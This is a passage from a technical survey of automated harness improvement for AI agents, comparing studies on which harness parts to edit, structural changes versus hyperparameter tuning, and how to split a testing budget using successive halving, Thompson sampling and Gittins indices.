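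Past gains from editing one part of the harness also don't reliably predict future gains from editing it. All three edits that the judge accepted for the 9B agent changed the lessons file, so that file accounted for the run's whole gain. But the next two edits to it scored about 0.03 below the incumbent, and the judge rejected both. There may have been little left to gain from changing that file.

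### Why studies disagree about prompts

The table lists the removal and addition results by type of part. Its columns use different benchmarks and scales, so results are comparable only within a column. Differences below 0.05 in the 4B column and below 0.035 in the 9B column are noise.

| Part | Lin and colleagues: gain when added alone | Xu and colleagues: loss when removed | Tian and colleagues, 4B: held-out loss | The same, 9B |
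|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | −2.3 | 1.5 | 0.027 (prompt and policy rewrites) | no separate test |
| Memory or lessons | 5.6 | no separate test | 0.120 | 0.076 |
| Skills | no separate test | 5.3 | no separate test | no separate test |
| Tools or scripts | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.090 | none accepted |
| Control code | 2.2 | no separate test | 0.001 (new code), 0.077 (exit gate) | −0.002 to 0.028 |

Much of the disagreement over whether prompts are worth editing is about what counts as a prompt. Tian and colleagues logged lessons under "prompts", and removing the lessons caused some of their largest losses, so prompts in this broader sense matter more than they first appear to.

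*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same improvement procedure to bug reports in eight programming languages with three models. In its system, memory and prompts overlap because both reach the model as input text. Memory differs only in that it is limited to 12 entries of up to 400 characters each and can't include details of individual tasks. When memory is full, the proposer must merge or drop old lessons before adding new ones, whereas it can always add another sentence to a prompt.

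Lin and colleagues in effect compared 12 specific lessons with 79 lines of general advice. Both were text, so their result supports writing specific lessons more than it supports avoiding prompts.

Xu and colleagues also told their editor to prefer skills, then scripts, helper agents and plugins, and to choose always-present text last because it takes up space in every run. The editor therefore probably put little useful content in prompts, so the 1.5-point loss may reflect its instructions more than the value of prompts.

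Yang and colleagues report the clearest success for prompt editing. One round of edits to the prompt and memory raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on 20 C++ bug-fixing development tasks from 10% to 62.5%. The main new rule was not to modify test files. The agent's repairs had often been correct, but they scored zero when the tests it added conflicted with the ones the grader installed. The rule helps on the benchmark but could do harm in a project whose maintainers want new tests with every repair.

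Short lessons can provide much of a harness's benefit. Yang and colleagues condensed the memories from all the languages into ten general lessons and gave an agent only those. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lessons recovered 48% to 68% of the gain from the full language-specific harness in Java, C++ and TypeScript, and all of it in Go and JavaScript. The rest of the gain in the first three languages seems to come from details the lessons left out, such as build commands.

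But adding a memory doesn't always improve an agent. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze the tools and basic instructions of a customer-service agent and changed only its stored knowledge. Each memory entry links a situation to a past failure and the action that fixes it, and a graph records which action should follow in each state. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 83.1% of tasks on τ²-Bench, compared with 55.5% for a plain agent. Two other memory methods scored 51.1% and 52.5%, below the plain agent. These results suggest that what goes into memory matters a great deal, but they compare whole methods, so they don't show whether editing the tools would have helped more.

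Tian and colleagues instead distinguish parts that give the agent a new capability from parts that enforce rules. The ledger, lessons and new tools add capabilities, and removing them caused most of the large losses. Exit gates, checkpoints and blocked actions enforce rules, and removing them usually made no measurable difference.

Enforcement seems to help, however, when an agent can do something but often fails to do it. The 4B agent delivered 88% of its held-out plans with its exit gate and 73% without it. In an earlier run with the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, every accepted edit was a tool or a rule that blocked certain actions, and the share of runs that submitted nothing fell from 23% to zero.

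Yang and colleagues also found that if control code refuses a submission until a test passes, an agent that can't run the test may never finish, so they allow only reminders. In the C++ example, the prompt tells the agent at the start to run the failing test, and control code repeats this advice when the agent seems about to submit without having done so. After the proposer added this reminder, the development score rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference of about two tasks out of 20.

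The same advice was also in the memory. Removing any one of the three would probably cost little, because the other two would remain.

### What the proposer gets to read

A proposer can only work on faults it knows about. Xu and colleagues found that when the editor changed the original harness without seeing any runs or earlier lessons, the edited harness performed worse than the original. The coding score fell from 73.4 to 63.2 and the web score from 69.9 to 65.0.

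The agent's own log can be misleading. In the C++ example, 16 of the 18 failures involved the clash over test files. The logs ended with the agent treating its repair as checked, and only the grader's record showed that the required tests had never run. A proposer that saw only the logs might have suggested more careful repairs, which would not have helped.

The contents of a failure report also affect which edits the proposer suggests. The report that Tian and colleagues gave their proposer focused on gates and checkpoints, which turned out to matter least, and omitted how often the agent submitted several drafts of a plan. The 9B agent did this in 25.5% of runs before improvement and 25.0% after, because no edit addressed it. The proposer made each suggestion in a single call with no tools, so it could not look for the problem itself. It also could not change what the report measured, because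 those settings were outside the files it could edit.

The proposer did not fix a fault it had not seen, but this does not show that it would have fixed the fault if the report had mentioned it.

Lin and colleagues try to avoid such gaps by giving the proposer evidence at several levels of detail. A separate agent writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed, then combines the reports into an overview. The proposer starts with the overview and can open the individual reports and original logs to check a conclusion. Every editable part is a separate file, so the proposer can see what it can change and undo one change without affecting the rest.

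A proposer may also keep returning to a familiar part. Yang and colleagues let each round change at most two parts. If recent rounds changed only the task instructions without a confirmed gain, the next round has to change something else.

### Making each edit predict its effect

A proposer can usually give a convincing reason for an edit. To test that reason, Lin and colleagues require the proposer to record the failure, its supposed cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. In the next round, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that don't work.

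Over nine rounds, 33.7% of the tasks the proposer expected to fix did improve, and it had named 51.4% of all the tasks that improved. Random guessing would have achieved 6.5% and 10.6%. The proposer was much worse at predicting harm. Only 11.8% of the tasks it flagged as at risk got worse, and it had flagged 11.1% of all the tasks that got worse, compared with 5.6% and 5.4% for random guessing.

The random baseline probably makes the predictions look better than they were. It appears to draw from all 89 tasks, but only tasks that sometimes fail can improve. If those were a quarter to a third of the tasks, guessing among them would be right about 20% to 26% of the time. The proposer's 33.7% is still higher, but not five times higher. Tasks that the agent solves only some of the time can also improve by luck, so a stricter baseline would draw from those.

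Predictions are harder to score when several edits are made at once. In the C++ example from Yang and colleagues, the proposer named 16 tasks that its new rule should fix. The next evaluation counted one named task as fixed and four as missed, but still marked the prediction as confirmed because the overall score had risen by 52.5 points. That result covers the whole round, so it can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the memory.

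Predictions can also cover the agent's behavior, such as whether it will call a new tool. Tian and colleagues accepted one edit that enabled a self-check whose instruction file did not exist. The edit did nothing, so the score didn't fall and the judge accepted it. They accepted three more inactive edits in their web-browsing experiment. They now require proof that the new code has run at least once before they judge its score.

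### An order of checks

Someone choosing what to edit can do the cheap checks first:

1. Read the report that the proposer will see. It should count every reason the scorer deducts points and include the grader's own record of each failed run.
2. Compare several runs of the same task. If some succeed, the agent can already do the work, and a short lesson tied to that situation may be enough. The editor used by Xu and colleagues has instructions to look for these cases first.
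3. If every run fails, match the part to the cause. Missing knowledge calls for a memory entry or a skill, and mechanical work that the agent keeps getting wrong calls for a script or tool. If the agent ignores a clear instruction, try a reminder in the control code.
4. Run the new version on a handful of tasks and check the logs to see whether the agent uses the new part. If it doesn't, fix that before paying for a full test.
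5. Write down which tasks should improve, which might get worse and what the agent should do differently. Run the named tasks several times, along with a sample of the others, because proposers are bad at predicting harm.
6. After several accepted edits, remove the parts one at a time. Where two parts refer to each other or give the same advice, remove them together as well. Delete a part only if the tests could have detected a loss large enough to matter.

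## Choosing between structural changes and hyperparameter tuning

Once an improver has chosen a part to work on, it can change the part's structure or tune its hyperparameters. For example, if an agent's document search keeps missing relevant files, the improver could write a new search method or raise the number of files returned from five to ten. Similarly, an agent that trains models could try a new network design or a different learning rate.

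### Where the line falls

Many of the examples come from *autoresearch*, Andrej Karpathy's small test bed for agents that do machine-learning research. The agent edits a single file, train.py, which trains a language model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). It keeps edits that lower the model's validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) prints some edits from one run. The agent changed one number in the optimizer from 0.95 to 0.97 at iteration 14, which is clearly tuning, and replaced one kind of normalization layer with another at iteration 27, which is clearly structural.

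Other edits are harder to classify. Changing a script's depth setting from 8 to 12 looks like tuning, but it adds four layers to the network. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) treated autoresearch as a tuning problem in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* Their program collected the 14 named constants at the top level of train.py. Most are learning rates, batch sizes and similar training settings, but four affect the network's structure: its depth, its width, the size of its attention heads, and the pattern of short-range and long-range attention across layers. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the same task but classifies it as "Architecture Design".

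*Towards Automated Deep Learning* (Zela, Klein and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers can write most architecture searches as hyperparameter tuning problems that need only two special kinds of setting. A categorical setting picks from a list with no natural order. A conditional setting exists only when another setting has a certain value, as the width of a twelfth layer matters only if the network has that many layers. One of the paper's examples is a network module made of five blocks. For each block, the search picks two inputs, an operation to apply to each input, and a way to combine the results. With five choices per block, the whole module has 25 categorical settings.

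The same ambiguity appears in harnesses. *Building LLM Agent Systems the Deep Learning Way* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies the arrangement of retrieval, memory and prompting modules as an agent's architecture, and token limits, the number of retrieved documents and the depth of a tree of reasoning steps as hyperparameters. But the depth of the tree could arguably count as architecture too, just as the depth of a network could.

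Counts of structural edits depend on the counting rule. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) counts only trials from the agents assigned to architecture, which gives 157 architecture changes in 1,197 trials (13.1%). The paper describes this as a lower bound because agents assigned to other areas sometimes rewrote the program's structure too.

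Whether the options fit in a fixed table with limits matters more to the budget than whether they are called structural changes or hyperparameters. A conventional optimizer can search the options in such a table, but a person or a language model has to think of a new kind of layer or workflow and write the code for it. Numerical settings also have an order that a search can use. If a learning rate of 0.02 works better than 0.01, then 0.03 is worth trying, but a good result with one kind of layer is little evidence of how another kind will perform.

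### Why a new structure needs its own tuning

Let V(s, h) be the true performance of structure s with settings h. The incumbent structure s₀ usually has settings h₀ that earlier tuning chose for it. The easiest way to test a new structure s₁ is to keep those settings and compare:

V(s₁, h₀) with V(s₀, h₀)

A fair test compares each structure at its own best settings:

maxₕ V(s₁, h) with maxₕ V(s₀, h)

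Suppose the current structure scores 70 with settings tuned for it. A new structure scores 68 with those same settings but would score 73 with its own tuned settings. Comparing the two under the same settings would reject the new structure, even though it is 3 points better when both are tuned.

The best hyperparameter setting can depend on the network's architecture. *Bag of Baselines for Multi-objective Joint Neural Architecture Search and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Guerrero-Viu, Hauns et al., 2021) gives the example of shake-shake, a technique that randomly scales a network's branches during training to prevent overfitting. Its strongest version works best for some architectures, but for others it gives poor results or makes training fail.

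The bias can also favor the new structure. Zela and colleagues cite a study by Melis and colleagues in which a well-tuned LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, beat a newer design found by automated search. The LSTM had looked worse partly because nobody had tuned it properly.

Both structures should therefore get about the same number of tries. If the new one got 20 tries and the old one got only one, the comparison would be unfair even if the settings had no effect, because luck alone would raise the best of 20 results by about 1.9 standard deviations on average (the winner's curse). Retesting the winner removes this inflation, but the old structure would still have had less tuning.

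Even researchers who know about this problem can run into it. Zela and colleagues searched 10 architectural choices and 7 training settings together on CIFAR-10, an image-classification benchmark. They used BOHB, which combines a statistical model of promising settings with successive halving, a method that starts many short runs and extends only the best. The search took 32 GPU-days and found a network with a test error of 3.18%, compared with 3.34% for ResNet-18, a standard design. But every network in the comparison used the same training settings, so they weren't tuned specifically for ResNet-18. The results also varied by 0.16 and 0.11 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

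When an agent changes both structure and settings in a single campaign, it is hard to tell which helped. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system that reads the literature, picks architectures and tunes them. On language-model training, the system reached a validation loss 22% below that of a single attempt by the same model, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of a better design from that of better settings.

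*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) separates the effect of tuning from the effect of structural changes by comparing three conditions. In the first, a GPT-5.4 agent runs about 100 five-minute experiments and may change anything in the training file. In the second, an agent runs the same number of experiments but may not change the architecture. In the third, the default network is trained once. The difference between the second and third results is the gain from tuning. The difference between the first and second is what the freedom to change the architecture adds for the same number of experiments. Someone running an improver could use the same three conditions before starting a long structural search.

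### What a share of variance measures

Another way to compare structure with tuning is to collect many results and ask how much of their variation the choice of structure explains. Group the results by structure. The share of variance explained, written η², is:

η² = Σⱼ nⱼ (mⱼ − m)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − m)²

yᵢ is a single score, m is the average of all the scores, and nⱼ and mⱼ are the number of scores and the average score for structure j. The top of the fraction is the variation between structures, and the bottom is the total variation. The remaining share, 1 − η², comes from settings and luck.

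This share depends heavily on which structures are compared. In the invented examples below, two designs have equal numbers of runs, and the scores within each design have a standard deviation of 0.04.

| Average scores of the two designs | Variance between designs | Variance within designs | Share explained by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.89 | 0.17² = 0.0289 | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 95% |
| 0.90 and 0.92 | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 6% |

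Tuning has the same effect in both rows. The share differs because the first comparison includes a very poor design, and adding a worse one would raise the share further.

The 95% is also a poor guide to what to do next. Once the agent drops the design that averages 0.55, all the remaining variation comes from settings and luck. In the second row, if settings cause the whole spread, the best of 20 random settings would score about 0.075 above its design's average, whereas switching designs gains only 0.02.

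### Li's 10,469 experiments

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports a share of 94% and concludes that language-model agents carry out genuine architecture search. Two agents, using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days on up to 16 GPUs. The task was to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Each system had a pretrained network (the backbone) that turns video frames into numerical features and a smaller network (the temporal encoder) that learns to read those features in order. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking collision videos above the others.

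The 94% comes from 838 of the experiments (8%), which covered 12 combinations of backbone and encoder. Li excluded the rest because they had incomplete records, ran before several software bugs were fixed, or belonged to combinations with fewer than ten runs. One bug leaked test data into the evaluation, and two others made the system ignore the agents' choices of loss function and pooling method. The agents didn't notice because they wrote configuration files and could not check whether the code applied them. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 as people fixed the bugs, while the best results of the four encoder families differed by only 0.023.

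The options also resembled the first row of the invented table. The best run with one backbone, DINOv3-B, scored 0.556, while the top 50 runs with another, V-JEPA 2, averaged 0.896. When Li took ten runs from each of 11 combinations, so that the most popular ones no longer dominated, the share fell from 94% to 50%. Among runs that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained 3.5%. Most of the effect of architecture therefore came from the choice of backbone.

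The share measures how much of the variation in scores architecture explains, so a high share doesn't show that the agents spent most of their effort on structure, either. An agent could use nearly all its runs for tuning and still produce a share of 94%. Being good at avoiding bad settings even raises the share, because it makes the scores within each design more alike.

On the second dataset, videos from FedEx vehicles, the share of variance attributed to architecture was 75%. This figure comes from 31 runs with randomly chosen configurations, so it isn't evidence about the agents. The published test statistics imply that these runs covered about 17 architecture combinations. With so few runs per combination, architecture would appear to explain about 53% of the variance on average even if it had no effect. The standard correction lowers the 75% to about 46%. A different backbone performed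 best on this dataset, which suggests that the best structure depends on the task.

The search also included tuning. An automatic module took promising proposals and generated variants, such as a range of learning rates. By Li's count, these sweeps made up 7.6% of all experiments and 13.0% of the top 100. The first figure is probably too low. The agents made at most five proposals in each of 1,683 rounds, for a maximum of 8,415, so at least 2,054 of the completed experiments must have come from another source, most likely the sweeps.

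There is a larger discrepancy in the scores. The paper gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign, but its table of search progress lists the agents' best score as 0.985 after 50 experiments. A running best can't be higher than the final best on the same measure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The claim that agents beat random search, by 0.985 to 0.965, uses these higher scores. The comparison was also uneven, because the agents' 50 experiments followed thousands of earlier ones, while random search started with no results.

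The author may also have a stake in the outcome, since Li's email address contains the name of Orze, the tool that ran the experiments.

Still, the advantage of V-JEPA 2 is too large to dismiss. All of the top 100 results used it, and 92 of the bottom 100 used DINOv3. But finding it did not require a sophisticated search. The best random search results all used V-JEPA 2 too, while the agents spent their first ten days on backbones designed for still images. Trying each backbone on a list of six a few times takes little compute.

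### Fourteen settings and one day of computing

Ferreira and colleagues compared search methods rather than types of change. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time on the autoresearch task, with five minutes per trial, and started from Karpathy's own settings, which score about 0.991 bits per byte. The researchers ran each method three times and didn't count the time language models took to respond.

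Two of the methods, TPE and CMA-ES, are widely used optimizers that use no information about language models. TPE compares the settings of good and bad trials and proposes new settings that resemble the good ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts and reshapes toward better results. The table shows the average best score and standard deviation across the three runs.

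| Method | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing the code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
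| Agent editing the code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The agent limited to the 14 settings hardly improved on the starting point. It made small changes from one trial to the next, about a seventh as large as TPE's. The same model did better when it could rewrite the code.

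Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical optimizers without closing it. For Opus 4.6, however, the gap to TPE is 0.0002, with a standard error of about 0.0019, so the two methods tied. In this experiment, the freedom to make any structural change brought no measurable advantage over a good search of 14 known settings.

Running out of memory is a particular problem here because several settings share the same memory limit. A deep network may fit on the GPU with a small batch of training text but crash with a large one, so the safe range for one setting depends on the others. The researchers recorded each crash as a score of 100, about a hundred times worse than a normal result. This steered TPE and CMA-ES away from similar settings. LLAMBO, a method that uses a language model to predict which settings will work, crashed in 48% of trials even though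 it had access to the results of earlier crashes.

Ferreira and colleagues infer from these figures that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of settings. A crash took less than 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 full trials, compared with about 282 for TPE, and lost time can't be the main reason. The agent that crashed least also had the worst score in the table. A high crash rate probably means that a method isn't learning from its results, which would also hurt its choice of other settings. When a failed trial uses as much of the budget as a successful one, as when a long training run crashes near the end, the failures themselves would waste a large share of the budget.

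### Combining an optimizer with a language model

Centaur, the hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues built, uses CMA-ES for most of the search. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the settings that CMA-ES proposes, along with the current CMA-ES distribution, the five best results and the last 20 trials. The model can keep or replace the proposal, and CMA-ES updates its distribution from the result either way.

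In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The model switched to short-range attention, which uses less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. The trial set a new best score for that run. But over the whole run, the model made 32% of the proposals and 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no better on average than the optimizer's. Giving it more control made the results worse. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, the score was 0.9902, little better than the starting point, although this test had only two runs.

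Centaur with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because each had only three runs and there were several versions of Centaur to pick from.

A test with a newer model was much less favorable to Centaur. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, ran Centaur with Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each of 11 problems. Centaur did worse on all of them than Ax, a conventional Bayesian optimizer that fits a statistical model to past results and uses that model's uncertainty to choose the next trial. Three of the problems involved tuning neural networks. The table gives the median gap between the best result each method found and the best possible result.

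| Problem | Quasi-random search | Ax | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 2.29 | 1.30 | 2.78 | 1.21 |
| Covertype | 10.40 | 3.63 | 9.36 | 3.50 |
| Dionis | 12.52 | 3.01 | 15.57 | 2.60 |

Sara is the researchers' own system, also with Opus 4.8. It reverses Centaur's arrangement by putting the language model in charge of a Bayesian optimizer. The language model can ask for suggestions, narrow the ranges, check how far to trust the statistical model, and accept or override each proposal. Without a description of the problem, Sara performed about as well as Ax. With a description, it started in a better region, which gave it a clear lead on simulated chemical reactions. The language model thus contributed mainly its knowledge of the subject. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) also reports that classical optimizers consistently beat language-model agents,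 which in this case used open-source models, and that a simple hybrid was competitive.

Brunzema and colleagues had more reason to refine Sara than Centaur, so the size of Sara's lead over Centaur is uncertain. They suggest that Centaur did worse because it starts with CMA-ES alone and then queries the model at a fixed rate. All their test problems had fixed lists of settings, so the results don't show whether a newer model that edits code would beat TPE.

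### How the two studies fit together

Li's results seem to favor structural changes, and those of Ferreira and colleagues seem to favor tuning, but the agents in the two studies had very different starting points. Li's dashcam agents began without a good design, and some of the available backbones were nearly useless for the task. Ferreira and colleagues' autoresearch agents began with a design that an expert had already chosen, and the best result improved on the starting score by less than 2%. TPE's "tuning" also included depth, width and attention pattern, which Li might have counted as architecture.

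*AutoScientists* (2026) lists the individual changes that a team of agents made on the autoresearch task, which together lowered the score from 0.9948 to 0.9777. More than half of that gain came from halving the batch size, a hyperparameter change that let the model take about twice as many training steps in five minutes.

Structural changes seem to matter most when the current design lacks something the task needs, such as features that capture motion in video. Once the design is adequate, more of the remaining gain probably comes from tuning hyperparameters. Two tasks are not enough to establish this as a rule, and neither study involved editing a harness.

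### When cheap runs predict expensive ones

Both kinds of search depend on short training runs, but the best choice for a short run may not be the best for a long one. Zela and colleagues trained many networks for different lengths of time and measured the correlation between the resulting rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Shorter run | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
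|---|---|---|---|
| 400 seconds | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 20 minutes | | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 1 hour | | | 0.86 |

Tripling the training time mostly preserved the networks' ranking, but the 400-second ranking had almost no correlation (0.05) with the three-hour one. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because nearly all the networks trained for three hours had already done well in shorter runs, and good networks are harder to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones.

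The learning rate carried over to longer runs better than the structure did, as its best value changed only slightly with more training. Runs of 400 seconds favored networks with fewer blocks in the first stage, but after an hour the number of blocks hardly mattered. Short runs favor designs that learn quickly, which are often small. The benefit of halving the batch size in *AutoScientists* could also shrink in longer runs, since extra training steps help most when there is time for only a few.

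A learning rate carries over less reliably when the model itself becomes larger. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) gives a best learning rate of 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. Using the smaller model's rate on the larger model would set it at nearly three times the best value. The best rate rises again with more training text, so it isn't safe to adjust for model size or amount of text alone.

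Guo and colleagues trained small language models to reason from such trends. They measured how far each method's best choice fell short, on a scale from 0 for the best known result to 1 for the worst. Across four tasks, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.247 before training and 0.035 after. Where the same settings were available at both scales, the trained model also did better than reusing the best settings from smaller runs. Few teams could repeat the training, because it used earlier results that took over a million GPU-hours to produce. But anyone can give a language model the results from two or three smaller sizes and ask for the trend, instead of copying the best choice at the smallest size.

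### A working order

These findings suggest the following procedure. The numbers of runs are rough starting points, and no experiment has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Put every option with a known range into one table of settings, including structural ones such as depth or whether an optional part is on. Keep a separate list of ideas that need new code.
2. If the current design is new or seems to lack something, explore structures first, and do it coarsely. Six designs with eight random settings each take 48 short runs. Drop a design only if its best result trails by more than tuning could plausibly recover.
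3. Tune the two or three remaining designs with equal budgets. Include the incumbent among them, and retest each winner before comparing them.
4. Give the tuning to a classical optimizer if the budget covers a hundred trials or more. Let a language model suggest the ranges and the first few trials, where its knowledge of the subject helps most, and record every crash as a very bad score.
5. With only a handful of trials, rely more on the language model and on trends from smaller runs. This will often be the case for harness settings. TPE's roughly 300 trials fitted into one day on one GPU, but 300 versions of a harness would cost about $60,000 at the $200 per version that Robeyns and colleagues paid.
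6. Before trusting short runs, train about ten varied configurations at both the short and the long budget. If the order changes a lot, use short runs only to remove clear failures, and lengthen the runs in steps of about three.
7. Go back to structural ideas when further tuning gains are too small for the tests to detect, or when most remaining failures have a cause that no setting affects.

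## Dividing the budget between proposing and testing changes

An improver has a limited number of task runs for testing changes. With 1,600 runs, it could test 160 candidates ten times each or four candidates 400 times each. A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent candidate, but with fewer runs per candidate, the improver is less likely to identify it.

### Many candidates or accurate tests

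Suppose the true success rates of the candidates vary around 50% with a standard deviation s, and each of n candidates gets k task runs. The improver picks the highest score. On average, its pick is better than a typical candidate by:

expected lead = Eₙ × s² / √(s² + 2500/k)

Eₙ is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve, and 2500/k is the variance that chance adds to each score, in squared percentage points. With s = 3 points and 1,600 runs in total, the results are:

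| Candidates | Runs each | Expected lead of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 400 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 200 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 160 | 10 | 1.5 |

Here, 8 to 16 candidates is best. With perfect tests, the best of 32 would lead by 6.2 points, so noise removes more than half of that lead. If the candidates varied by 10 points instead of 3, about 32 would be best, because larger differences are easier to detect.

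This calculation gives every candidate the same number of runs. An improver can do better by using early results to move runs away from weak candidates.

### Successive halving

Successive halving tests every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, and repeats with more runs for each survivor. Every round gets an equal share of the budget. With 32 candidates and 1,600 runs, it works like this:

| Round | Candidates | New runs each | Runs in the round | Total per survivor |
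|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10 | 320 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 320 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 320 | 70 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 320 | 150 |
| 5 | 2 | 160 | 320 | 310 |

Each finalist gets 310 runs, compared with 50 under equal sharing. Chance typically shifts the difference between two finalists by about 4 points, compared with 10 points at 50 runs each.

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, adapted the method to model training, where a "run" is a stretch of training and the score changes as training continues. Rank the candidates from best to worst, and let tᵢ be the number of steps after which the scores of candidate i and the best candidate are close enough to their final values to show which is better. These budgets are then enough to find the best of n candidates:

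successive halving: 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ × maxᵢ i(1 + tᵢ)

equal sharing: n × t₂

Equal sharing has to give every candidate enough steps to separate the best from its closest rival. Successive halving needs that many only for candidates that are hard to distinguish from the best. If the closest of 31 rivals takes 300 steps to rule out and the others take 10 each, the formulas give a total of 6,020 steps for halving and 9,600 for equal sharing. But if all 31 rivals take 300 steps each, the guarantee for halving requires 96,320. Halving therefore saves steps when most candidates are clearly worse than the best, which may not be true of a batch of small prompt edits.

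In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments on tuning ordinary machine-learning models, successive halving typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than the baselines. It also checks scores only about 2n times for n candidates, regardless of the budget, which helps when scoring a half-trained model takes a lot of compute. Someone who doesn't know the right budget can start small and keep doubling it, and will use in total at most twice the budget that would have been enough.

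*An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) summarizes a proof that, on the hardest problems, no method can make the chance of picking the wrong candidate shrink faster than roughly exp(−T / (H log K)). T is the number of tests, K is the number of candidates, and H is larger when the candidates are closer in quality. Successive halving comes close to this limit.

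The main danger is dropping the best candidate early. In the example, suppose one candidate is truly 5 points better than the other 31, which are all equally good. After ten runs each, it has only about a 62% chance of ranking in the top half and being kept. With a 20-point lead, the chance is about 90%.

More runs in the first round reduce this risk, but they don't help with candidates that start slowly. The improver may drop a slow-learning network that would have overtaken the others with more training. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that when nobody knows how quickly scores settle, no amount of early evidence can completely rule out a candidate. The ranking of Zela and colleagues' networks after 400 seconds barely matched their ranking after three hours. The improver may also drop a new tool too early if it helps with only a fifth of tasks, because a ten-task first round has an 11%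 chance of including none of them.

### Thompson sampling and Gittins indices

Unlike successive halving, which changes its plan only between rounds, Thompson sampling chooses the next candidate after every test. It keeps a probability distribution for each candidate's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and tests the candidate with the highest draw.

Suppose candidate A has solved 60 of 100 tasks and candidate B has solved 5 of 10. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, B has about a 25% chance of being better, so it gets about a quarter of the next tests. If B reaches 50 of 100, that chance falls to about 8%. Weak candidates get a shrinking share of the tests, but none is dropped permanently.

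However, the basic version of Thompson sampling tries to get as many successes as possible during testing, whereas a success is useful to an improver only as information about which candidate to keep. Once candidate A looks good, most of the runs go to A, even when testing candidate B would reveal more about which is better. For this reason, Jamieson and Talwalkar treat finding the best option and maximizing reward along the way as separate problems.

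A Gittins index also takes the price of testing into account. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial by Ziv Scully and Alexander Terenin, explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The index is the guaranteed gain at which the improver would be indifferent between accepting that gain and continuing to test the candidate. If one test at cost c reveals a candidate's true gain X, the index α solves:

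E[max(X − α, 0)] = c

Suppose a new tool has a 30% chance of gaining 4 points, and testing it uses budget worth 0.3 points. Its index is 3, because 0.3 × (4 − 3) = 0.3. A prompt edit with a 50% chance of gaining 2 points, whose test uses budget worth 0.1 points, has an index of 1.8. If the improver can adopt only one of them, it should test the tool first and stop if the tool works. This order gains an average of 1.53 points after subtracting the budget spent on tests, compared with 1.50 for testing the prompt edit first.

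Ranking candidates by the Gittins rule is optimal only when the improver has to finish testing a candidate before adopting it, and when testing one candidate gives no information about the others. The example from Hay and colleagues, in which no fixed priority score gave the right order, does not meet the first condition because their agent could adopt an option without examining it.

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) applies the rule to choosing a combination of model, prompt and settings. The program tests the candidate with the highest index in small batches. It stops when the candidate with the highest index has already completed the whole benchmark. If someone needs an answer earlier, it recommends the candidate whose estimated score minus one standard deviation is highest, so that lucky early results count for less.

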